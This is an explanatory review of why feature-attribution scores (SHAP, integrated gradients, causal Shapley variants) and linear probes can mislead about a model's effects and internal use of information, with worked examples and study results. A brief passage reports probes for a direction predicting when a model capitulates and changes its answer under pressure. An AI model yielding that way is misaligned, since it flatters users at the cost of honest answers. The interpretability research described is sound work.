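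Comparing a feature's SHAP values across people can give the wrong direction for its effect when features interact. Take f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero. The SHAP value of x₁ is then x₁x₂/2. A person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets +0.5, and a person with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1 gets −1. Comparing the two suggests that raising x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the output, but for the first person that change would raise the output from 1 to 2.

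Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend the linear formula to smooth, curved models. They consider methods whose scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a fixed reference point, are zero for features the model ignores, and add together when models are added together. Each score from such a method equals the slope times the feature's signed distance from the reference, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and they prove a limit on its size that grows with the model's greatest curvature and the number of features. For a nearly linear model, the score's sign and whether the feature's value is above or below the reference are therefore usually enough to work out the direction of the effect. For a model that bends sharply, the remainder can outweigh the slope term.

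To show direction, *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear summary to the model's predictions and prints the summary's signed coefficients, with their uncertainty, next to the mean absolute SHAP values. It also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the summary captures. In the three-feature model, the standardised coefficients would be about +0.55 for a, −0.55 for b and 0 for c. The summary would capture only about 60% of the variation, so the reader could see that it leaves something out.

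Another approach is to compute Shapley values for pairs of records. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) applies this to house prices and checks whether the scores have the expected sign, positive for floor area and building grade and negative for traffic noise. The pairwise versions matched expectations more often than the other methods on all three features. But this test measures agreement with what people already believe, so a model that had learned something surprising but true about its data would do badly.

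### When the score cannot settle the direction

In a linear model, a reader who knows a feature's score, its value and its mean can work out the direction of the feature's effect, unless the value is exactly average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for more flexible models, even all three may not help the reader determine the direction.

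Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the reference data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

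Two models with one feature each show the problem. Suppose the feature's reference value is 0 and a person's value is 10. In model A, the output equals the feature, so it is 0 at the reference and 10 for this person. In model B, the output also starts at 0, rises by 3 per unit until the feature reaches 5, and then falls by 1 per unit, so it peaks at 15 and is 10 for this person. With only one feature, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the whole difference in output, which is +10 in both models. But increasing the feature slightly from 10 would raise the output of model A and lower the output of model B.

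Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the set of possible models is rich enough, it includes a model for every combination of a SHAP score and a behaviour near a person's values. The score therefore doesn't help decide whether the person should increase or decrease the feature.

The theorem limits how well any rule can use the scores to tell whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. The rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst and its success rate on the falling model it handles worst can't add up to more than 100%. A coin toss reaches 100%, since it is right half the time on each, and so does always answering "rising". The limit applies even if the rule takes the person's values and the reference data into account, so looking at the feature's value next to a single score does not get round it.

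The theorem requires the reference data to include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which they nearly always do. It also requires the set of possible models to include ones that behave either way inside the neighbourhood and take whatever shape is needed outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks, a common type of neural network made up of linear pieces, meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

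Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that these are worst cases and that training may rarely produce a model like B. The first is a calculation with the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2, a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the person's value is 1. They find that the score and the slope have different signs in a quarter to a half of these models. That range is right if the reference values average zero, but not in general. If n is 2 and the reference values have a mean of 0.7 and a mean square of 0.6, the signs differ in only about 8% of models.

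The second reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after increases or after decreases. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted this about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

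The experiment is good evidence against reading a score's sign as the direction of the feature's effect, but weaker evidence against the defence in the previous part. Its rule checked only whether the score exceeded a threshold, and ignored whether the feature's value was above or below the reference. With symmetric features, that rule would have been close to guessing even on a perfectly linear model. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, which suggests that ignoring the reference mattered. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score would always match the sign of the effect. But the results with the minimum were still often close to guessing, so the position of the reference can't be the whole explanation.

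The theorem does not apply to a method that violates one of its premises. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method that scores parts of an input without requiring the scores to add up to the prediction. The theorem therefore does not prove that these scores must fail, but this does not show that they indicate the direction of a feature's effect.

### Whether more scores would help

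Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers the scores for a single record, while a dependence plot uses scores from many records. Günther and colleagues cover that case too. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other records that the prediction alone would allow.

By this standard, a reader learns nothing from SHAP values about a decision tree of unlimited depth, however many records are explained. SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained record. A deep enough tree can match the SHAP values by adjusting its outputs in tiny regions, and still give any output at the other records. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs and can't match every combination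 of SHAP values and outputs at other records.

The result also applies to additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, although the formula for additive models holds for them exactly. A dependence plot shows such a model's curve correctly at each plotted point, but the curve could take any values in between. A reader who draws a line through the points assumes that the model is fairly smooth.

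That assumption is often reasonable, and Günther and colleagues set a very strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. Most readers who saw a thousand points on a rising line would think a rising curve very likely, but this evidence doesn't meet the standard. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to later work, and recommend that explanations come with information about how complex or stable the model is.

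Günther and colleagues' results also limit Bilodeau and colleagues' case for gradients. A gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but it doesn't show how small the change must be. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, even when its size is limited, and become informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change.

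### Asking the model directly

A user with access to the model can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and work out how many model runs it takes to find out whether the model reacts to a feature at all. The test draws random values near the feature's current value and checks whether the output changes. It requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

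In their example, the features are ten pixels containing a watermark on an X-ray. The user wants to know whether changing these pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect such a change roughly 90% of the time, without false alarms. Most of those runs are needed because the ten features vary together. With the same settings, their formula for a single feature gives a detection rate of 92% after five runs.

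Finding the direction for one person can take even less computation. In the example with two models, the user could try the values 9 and 11. Model A returns 9 and 11, and model B returns 11 and 9, so two runs are enough to tell the models apart, which the SHAP value could not do. The user still has to decide how large a change to test, because in model B, lowering the feature from 10 to 9 raises the output from 10 to 11, but lowering it to 2 reduces the output to 6.

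## Why a model's reliance on a feature is not an effect in the world

Changing a feature and running the model again shows how the prediction changes, but not how the real outcome would change if the feature did. The two changes can differ even when the attribution is exact and the model's predictions are never wrong.

### A sensor that only measures noise

Suppose an engineer wants to know a signal z but cannot measure it cleanly. Sensor A reads z + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to z. Sensor B reads d alone. The best model subtracts one from the other:

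f = A − B = (z + d) − d = z

This model always predicts z correctly. B's weight is −1, the same size as A's, so raising B's reading by one unit lowers the prediction by one unit. But knowing B alone does not help predict z, and neither tampering with sensor B nor increasing the disturbance would change z. The negative weight describes how the model uses B and does not mean that B lowers the signal.

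B is a suppressor, a feature that helps a model by removing noise from another feature. If z and d are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance, the best prediction from A alone is A/2, with an average squared error of half the variance of z. Adding B reduces the error to zero, so a method that gives B a high rank correctly identifies it as important for prediction.

In a 2014 neuroimaging paper, Stefan Haufe and several colleagues pointed out that linear models can give weight to suppressors in this way. The remedy they proposed, as Martin and Haufe (2026) explain in *cc-Shapley*, amounts to relating each feature to the target separately instead of reading the weights of a joint model. In the sensor example, A rises by one unit for each unit of z and B does not change with z, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.

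Scoring features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. In the earlier model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, although the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe illustrate the same point with an outcome that is the product of two independent variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they mistakenly state that neither variable has any importance alone. Learning that one variable is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

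### Confounding

A confounder is a variable that causes both a feature and the outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to move, and the machine prints a marker on the image. Of 100 severely ill patients, 80 have the marker and 60 have pneumonia. Of 100 other patients, 20 have the marker and 10 have pneumonia. Within each group, the marker and pneumonia are unrelated.

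Overall, 50% of patients with the marker have pneumonia, compared with 20% of those without it. A model that sees only the marker should predict these percentages. The average prediction is 35%, so the marker gets a SHAP value of +15 percentage points when it is present. Erasing the marker from the image would lower the prediction by 30 points but would not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

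If the hospital also recorded severity, a well-fitted model would give the marker no weight, because the marker adds no information about pneumonia that severity doesn't already provide. Adding a feature can therefore remove a misleading weight, but it can also create one. In the sensor example, B gets a weight only because A is in the model.

Researchers often use attribution maps to look for shortcuts like the marker, but with images the maps can be wrong even about the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in a third there was no watermark. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their score for separating the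 two animals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures whichever version of the training pictures the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues took absolute values of the scores before making this comparison, so the signed maps might have differed more. Still, a highlighted watermark in a map of absolute values is poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

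### Collider bias

A collider is a variable with two separate causes. Sensor A is one, because both z and d affect its reading. When A reads 10, z must be 8 if d is 2, and 5 if d is 5. Overall, z and d are unrelated, but among readings with the same A, z falls by exactly as much as d rises. This association is called collider bias. It appears only because the analyst holds a common effect fixed, and it is the source of B's negative weight.

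Martin and Haufe give a medical version. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against instructions, and the blood glucose reading G follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, averaging 60, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. But a glucose reading of 125 means something different after different breakfasts. By their formula, the probability of diabetes is about 81% if C was 30 and about 3% if C was 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose.

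Shapley values average over the case where glucose is unknown and the case where it is known. Breakfast size doesn't help predict diabetes in the first case, but a large breakfast lowers the predicted risk in the second, so large breakfasts get negative scores. Someone who read the chart as a list of effects would conclude that eating a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

### What changed when Martin and Haufe added causal context

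Their alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the averaging but changes how the other features enter. The contribution of feature Xⱼ alongside a set S of other features becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here an imagined experimenter sets the values of S, whereas an ordinary Shapley value uses the observed ones. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 125 artificially, that number is no longer evidence of what the patient ate or whether the patient has diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away. Large breakfasts then get a score of exactly zero instead of a negative score. Glucose stays important and gets the credit for the extra precision that comes from knowing about breakfast.

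In a second simulation the sign reversed. Body-mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise average blood sugar and affect a glucose test, which makes the two blood measurements colliders. BMI alone was positively associated with diabetes, but the ordinary Shapley values for high BMI were negative. This happened because two thirds of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least one of the colliders is known. The cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe wrote the equations by hand, so the simulation proves that a reversal can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

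They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and looked at how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature to the model. When the second feature was almost purely a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its stand-alone value, but setting it by intervention did not. In this test, an algorithm recovered the causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear systems with the kind of noise they used but not in general.

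The one real dataset contains protein concentrations in cells, sorted into three levels, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the protein PKA. For the protein Jnk, the Shapley and cc-Shapley values both resembled its stand-alone association with PKA. PKC had a slightly positive association alone but mixed or negative Shapley values, while its cc-Shapley values were positive. High levels of P38 also had many negative Shapley values, and their cc-Shapley values were closer to the stand-alone association.

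This is weaker evidence than the simulations. Martin and Haufe computed the scores on 10,000 artificial records from a model they had fitted to the data, and had no true effects to compare the scores with. The dataset includes experimental interventions on proteins, but they used that information to fit their model, not to test the scores.

A cc-Shapley value also does not estimate an effect. It removes spurious associations that come from holding colliders fixed, but by design it keeps a feature's own association with the outcome, whatever produces that association. Glucose scores highly although lowering the reading would not cure diabetes. The X-ray marker would keep its +15 points if it were the only feature. If severity were also a feature, the marker would still average +7.5 points, because half the weight goes to the comparison in which severity is unknown.

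### The customer-retention simulation

The subscriber example from the SHAP documentation has several of these problems at once. Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they knew every true effect. The three features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values were each customer's discount, the advertising money spent on them and the number of bugs they reported. Of these, only the discount affects renewal, and its SHAP values showed that effect in the wrong direction.

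| Feature | Effect suggested by the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Result of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Raises it slightly | Large negative effect: wrong |
| Ad spend | Raises renewal | None | No evidence of an effect: right |
| Bugs reported | Raises renewal | None | Not tried; a confounder is unmeasured |
| State of the economy | Raises renewal | Raises it | Not needed |
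| Sales calls | Raises renewal, but too little | Raises it | Not tried |

Salespeople in the simulation give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less. By the formula in the code, going from no discount to the maximum of 50% raises the odds of renewal by about 19%, while one more unit of need multiplies them by about 3.5. The data doesn't include need, so the model uses a small discount as a sign of high need.

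Ad spend is a different case, because the data include everything that confounds it. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often. The model could have used those two features directly, but XGBoost, the software that fitted it, favours simple models, and ad spend summarises both in one number. Dillon and colleagues point out that mistaking ad spend for a cause is the more dangerous error in practice. The claim that advertising increases renewals sounds like common sense, so people are less likely to check it than the claim that bugs do, which sounds absurd.

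Double machine learning estimates effects when the confounders are in the data. The analyst trains one model to predict ad spend from the other features and a second to predict renewal from the same features, then checks whether the errors of the first model correlate with the errors of the second. For ad spend, the result showed no sign of an effect (P = 0.85). For the discount, the method estimated a large negative effect, because adjusting for measured features does not remove the influence of an unmeasured one. Dillon and colleagues recommend randomised experiments for such cases, or methods that use partial randomness, such as a cut-off that decides who qualifies.

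Sales calls need the opposite treatment from ad spend. Calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which also raise renewal, so a model with both features attributes part of the calls' effect to the interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. An analyst has to know which variables cause which to decide whether to add or drop a feature.

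They suggest that an analyst who doesn't know is generally safer adjusting for more features, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide real effects, while too little tends to produce false ones. The sensors are a counterexample. Suppose we use double machine learning to estimate the effect of B on the target, adjusting for A. If z and d have equal variances, the part of B that A doesn't predict is (d − z)/2, and the part of the target that A doesn't predict is (z − d)/2, so the estimated effect is −1. The true effect is zero, and the estimate would have been zero without the adjustment. Their advice works for ad spend in the simulation, where no feature is a consequence of renewal. It can fail badly when a feature is a consequence of the outcome, as test results are of a disease.

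### Which records to average over

Researchers disagree about which records should supply the values SHAP substitutes for missing features. Janzing and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of two identical inputs, argue for using all records. They object that SHAP's developers treated this only as an approximation to drawing from records that match the known features, and that others then "improved" SHAP in the wrong direction. By contrast, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that an analyst who wants to understand the process behind the data should account for dependencies between features.

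Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Drawing from all records measures how the model's output changes when we change one input and leave the others alone, while drawing from matching records measures how the expected output changes when we learn that input's value.

In the sensor example, suppose z is 3 and d is 1, so A reads 4, B reads 1 and the model correctly predicts 3.

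| Where the missing values come from | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|
| All records | +4 | −1 |
| Records that match the known feature | +2.5 | +0.5 |

The −1 is B's weight times its reading. The +0.5 is the average change in the expected signal from learning B's reading after A's and before it. Someone who knows only that A reads 4 would expect the signal and the disturbance to be 2 each, so learning from B that the disturbance is only 1 raises the expected signal to 3. Learning B's reading before A's does not change the expected signal.

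So the same feature in the same record gets opposite signs, and each is correct for the question it was computed to answer. Neither score measures the effect of B on the signal, which is zero. The choice of distribution determines what the score measures about the model or about the information in the data. With either distribution, an analyst would still need a causal argument to conclude anything about changing B in the world.

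### Attribution methods that take a causal graph

Several methods ask the user for that causal knowledge, usually as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They differ in what they do with it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, point out that two similar-looking methods give a set S of features different values:

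causal Shapley values: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

do-Shapley values: v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Causal Shapley values describe how the model's output f would respond if someone changed the real features and let the consequences spread through the causal graph. Do-Shapley values describe how the outcome Y would respond to the same change. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects.

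Martin and Haufe compared these methods on the breakfast example.

| Method | High glucose | Large breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | Positive | Negative |
| Causal Shapley values | Positive | Negative |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, adapted to the outcome | Positive | Zero |
| cc-Shapley values | Positive | Zero |
| do-Shapley values | Zero | Zero |

The causal Shapley values were misleading about breakfast even though Martin and Haufe supplied the true causal model. The prediction depends on G − 0.4C, where G is glucose and C is breakfast size. Each extra unit of breakfast raises glucose by 0.4, which cancels the 0.4 that the model subtracts, so eating more leaves the prediction unchanged. But half of the score comes from the comparison in which glucose is already fixed, and there a larger breakfast lowers the prediction. The score is correct for the model, which subtracts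 0.4C from G.

Martin and Haufe fault do-Shapley for the zeros in the last row, because it gives no credit to glucose, the informative feature. But those zeros are correct for someone who wants to know what would change a patient's diabetes, since neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes the disease in this example.

Sun and colleagues propose another method, DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to each arrow of the graph and adds up the credit on the arrows that leave each feature. They say it is meant to explain one prediction, not to estimate an average effect. In their illustration, one more point of BMI raises a person's predicted risk of a heart attack by 1 percentage point on average, and one hour less sleep raises it by 2. Adding these average effects gives a risk 9 percentage points higher for someone with 5 more points of BMI and 2 hours less sleep than a reference person. The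 model predicts a risk 11 percentage points higher, because the two factors reinforce each other. An attribution might divide the 11 points into 6.5 for BMI and 4.5 for sleep. A doctor who quoted the 6.5 as the benefit of losing the weight would be treating a share of a joint effect as the effect of losing the weight alone.

Causal Integrated Gradients (CIG) adds a causal graph to integrated gradients. Suppose a model outputs x₂, where x₂ = 2x₁ plus some independent variation, and the reference is zero. For an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 7, ordinary integrated gradients assigns all 7 to x₂, the only feature the model uses. CIG assigns 6 to x₁, because x₁ contributed 6 of x₂'s value, and the remaining 1 to x₂. In practice, the software learns the relation between x₁ and x₂ from data, but the user must specify which causes the other.

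Michiels and colleagues tested CIG on simulated data by comparing its ranking of features with the ranking by true causal effect on the model's output. For features with no causes of their own in the graph, the agreement was nearly perfect, though CIG had access to the simulation's own equations. So CIG is good at tracing a prediction back to its upstream causes, but an accurate graph of the features doesn't establish that the model's use of them matches what causes the outcome. If the X-ray marker were the only feature, the graph would have no arrows and therefore no errors in them, and CIG would still give the marker all of the attribution.

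### When the graph is wrong

Michiels and colleagues also measured what happens when the user's graph contains mistakes. They simulated gene activity in developing cells, where a known set of "backbone" genes drives development, and trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed. They then checked how near the top of CIG's ranking the backbone genes came, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. With the correct graph, CIG scored 97.8. They then corrupted a growing share of the arrows among the backbone genes:

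| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them, and direction is often the hardest part of a graph to learn from observational data. Errors among background genes, which play no part in development, made almost no difference.

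The tolerance for false arrows is encouraging, but it may not apply to the mistakes people actually make. Michiels and colleagues suggest that a false arrow does little harm because there is no real dependence for the software to learn, so the arrow's weight shrinks towards zero. But researchers usually draw a false arrow because two features are correlated, for example through an unmeasured common cause. The software would then find a dependence and could pass credit along the false arrow.

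A missing cause can also distort the size of the scores. In another simulation, Michiels and colleagues took features with two causes and removed one cause from the graph. The typical error in CIG's computed indirect effects was then about 75% of their true size, compared with about 29% in a similar test with the graph intact. The scale in the gene experiment depends only on rank, so it would show such errors only if they changed the order of the genes.

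Michiels and colleagues trained a network on real data to recognise immune cells exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. No true graph exists for these cells, so they took one from a database of published findings. CIG ranked the genes that regulate the response higher than ordinary integrated gradients and a version of SHAP did. The other two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. Part of CIG's advantage is built in, because it moves credit upstream and so favours genes that its graph places upstream. The graph doesn't explain all of the advantage, because in the simulated cells CIG used the same graph for six stages of development and picked out the right regulators for each. SHAP did so for two stages and integrated gradients for none.

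Michiels and colleagues write that CIG "recovers causal drivers under the supplied structure". In their ethics statement, they write that the scores are for choosing candidate genes to test in experiments and are "not to be interpreted as definitive causal or clinical claims". The two statements are compatible as long as the reader keeps the condition "under the supplied structure". A summary that said only that CIG "recovers causal drivers" would make the claim they warn against.

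## Why information a probe can decode may not be used by the model

The scores in the previous sections are for a model's inputs. Researchers also look for information inside the network, often with a probe. When the probe's accuracy is high, they often claim that the model "encodes and uses" that information.

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the label:

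ŷ = w·a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along it. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy, ideally on inputs not used to fit the probe.

A probe's high accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear formula can predict the label from the activations, at least for inputs of that kind. Saying that the model uses this information also assumes that later layers read the decoded direction and that the output depends on what they read. Training a probe can't test these assumptions, because it doesn't involve anything the model computes after the chosen layer.

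### Many directions can give the same accuracy

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, so its activations are (y, y). A probe can decode y perfectly from the first number, the second, or their average. If the rest of the network reads only the second number, a probe that reads only the first has found a direction that has no effect on the model's output.

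Ordinary fitting can actively favour such directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that a probe gives to each direction v, after choosing directions along which the activations are uncorrelated:

wᵥ = cov(v, f) / (σᵥ² + λ/n)

The numerator is the covariance between the activations along v and the target f, σᵥ² is the variance along v, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a chance association with f. If the covariance is 0.00002 and the variance is 0.000001, the weight is 20. A direction with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of only 0.5. Setting λ/n to 0.01 reduces the first weight to 0.002 and barely changes the second.

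Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. They took the activations for one person, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. They compared a probe without a penalty, a probe with one, and a direction fitted directly to the results of such swaps.

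| Direction | Error in decoding the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to the results of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The best decoder was useless for changing the output, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Some of its low decoding error must come from overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same 8,000 examples they used to fit the decoder. But they got the same pattern in a small transformer where they could list every possible input up to a certain length, so there was no sampling noise to fit. They chose the size of the penalty by how well the swaps worked, so the result doesn't show that a penalty chosen in the usual way would do as well.

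Accuracy doesn't determine which features a probe relies on either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained probes to recognise true statements and varied the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 without a penalty.

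### Control tasks and amnesic probing

An early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags, which is only possible by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The network's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar.

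A selective probe can still find information that the model doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by removing it. They trained a probe on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. They repeated this on what was left, with a new probe each time, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words in this test, and without any deletion it predicted about 94% of them correctly.

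| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
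| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find the boundaries of phrases, yet deleting this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. This is weak evidence because there were only six properties and the number of deleted directions varied widely. For grammatical relations, deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions at random did nearly as much damage as deleting the chosen ones.

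*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found that random deletion did more harm than the original method in two of three cases. Random deletion did not do more harm than Mean Projection or LEACE, two newer methods that remove the target information more precisely.

Probe accuracy may still be a rough guide to whether a model uses a direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predicted when a model would give in and change its answer. In two models, the probes scored 0.632 and 0.710, and deleting the directions had no effect. In a third, the probe scored 0.778, and deleting the direction lowered the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold.

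### A model that counts objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with interventions in a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. This kind of model divides an image into patches and keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch. The model computes its answer from an extra token, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image.

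Researchers trained probes to decode the number of objects in an image from a single token. They also ran the model on 20 pairs of images with different counts and copied tokens from one run to the other. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from tokens for patches that contained an object. But copying such a token from an image with two objects to an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch looked the same in both images. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect.

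This information is clearly present but unused. It must be unused after the last layer, because no later computation uses the object tokens.

The results for the CLS token are harder to interpret. Probes could decode the count from it by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention may still be writing new information into the CLS token after the middle layers. If so, later layers could overwrite the copied count, and the lack of an effect in the middle layers wouldn't show that the model ignores the count there.

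The object tokens in the middle layers seem to carry only a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied one token from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A probe for the exact count in one token could easily miss this rough information.

### A truth probe split into features

Tiwari and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to judge them falsely. They used an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" in 18.1% of cases, so the direction does affect its answers.

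They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 features at a time. For one set, they chose the features whose directions aligned best with the probe's. For another, they considered both alignment and how active each feature was.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
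| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its activation times its alignment with the probe, so sorting features by alignment alone can give a high rank to one that is rarely active. This is like ranking the inputs of a linear model by their coefficients and ignoring their values.

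The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this result supports. Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective set of features using only the probe and the activations, without information about the model's answers. So the probe was a good guide to what the model used, once they took activation into account. The set chosen by both alignment and gradient is the best evidence that what a probe decodes can differ from what the model uses. It barely changed the probe's output but flipped twice as many answers as the best-aligned features did.

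It is also unclear whether the model uses these features to represent truth. In a test of 800 statements, removing a set of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Features that only make the model more likely to output the word "True" could produce the same pattern. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task.

### A perfect probe at every layer

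In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two kinds of text problem to Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. In one, the model follows written directions and works out whether they lead back to the start. In the other, it evaluates logical expressions made of words such as "true", "and" and "not".

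A probe that used all the activations told the two kinds of problem apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since only one kind of problem contains words like "left". The perfect score doesn't show where the model works out positions, or whether it does so at all.

The intervention deleted the direction from the average image token to the average text token, one layer at a time. Deleting it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on the logic problems by 5.6 points. The drop was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, deletion at layer 20 had no effect.

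A model can also depend heavily on a direction that decodes poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another model that handles images and text, the corresponding direction separated the two kinds of problem with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet deleting it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 76 points and barely changed accuracy on a logic task.

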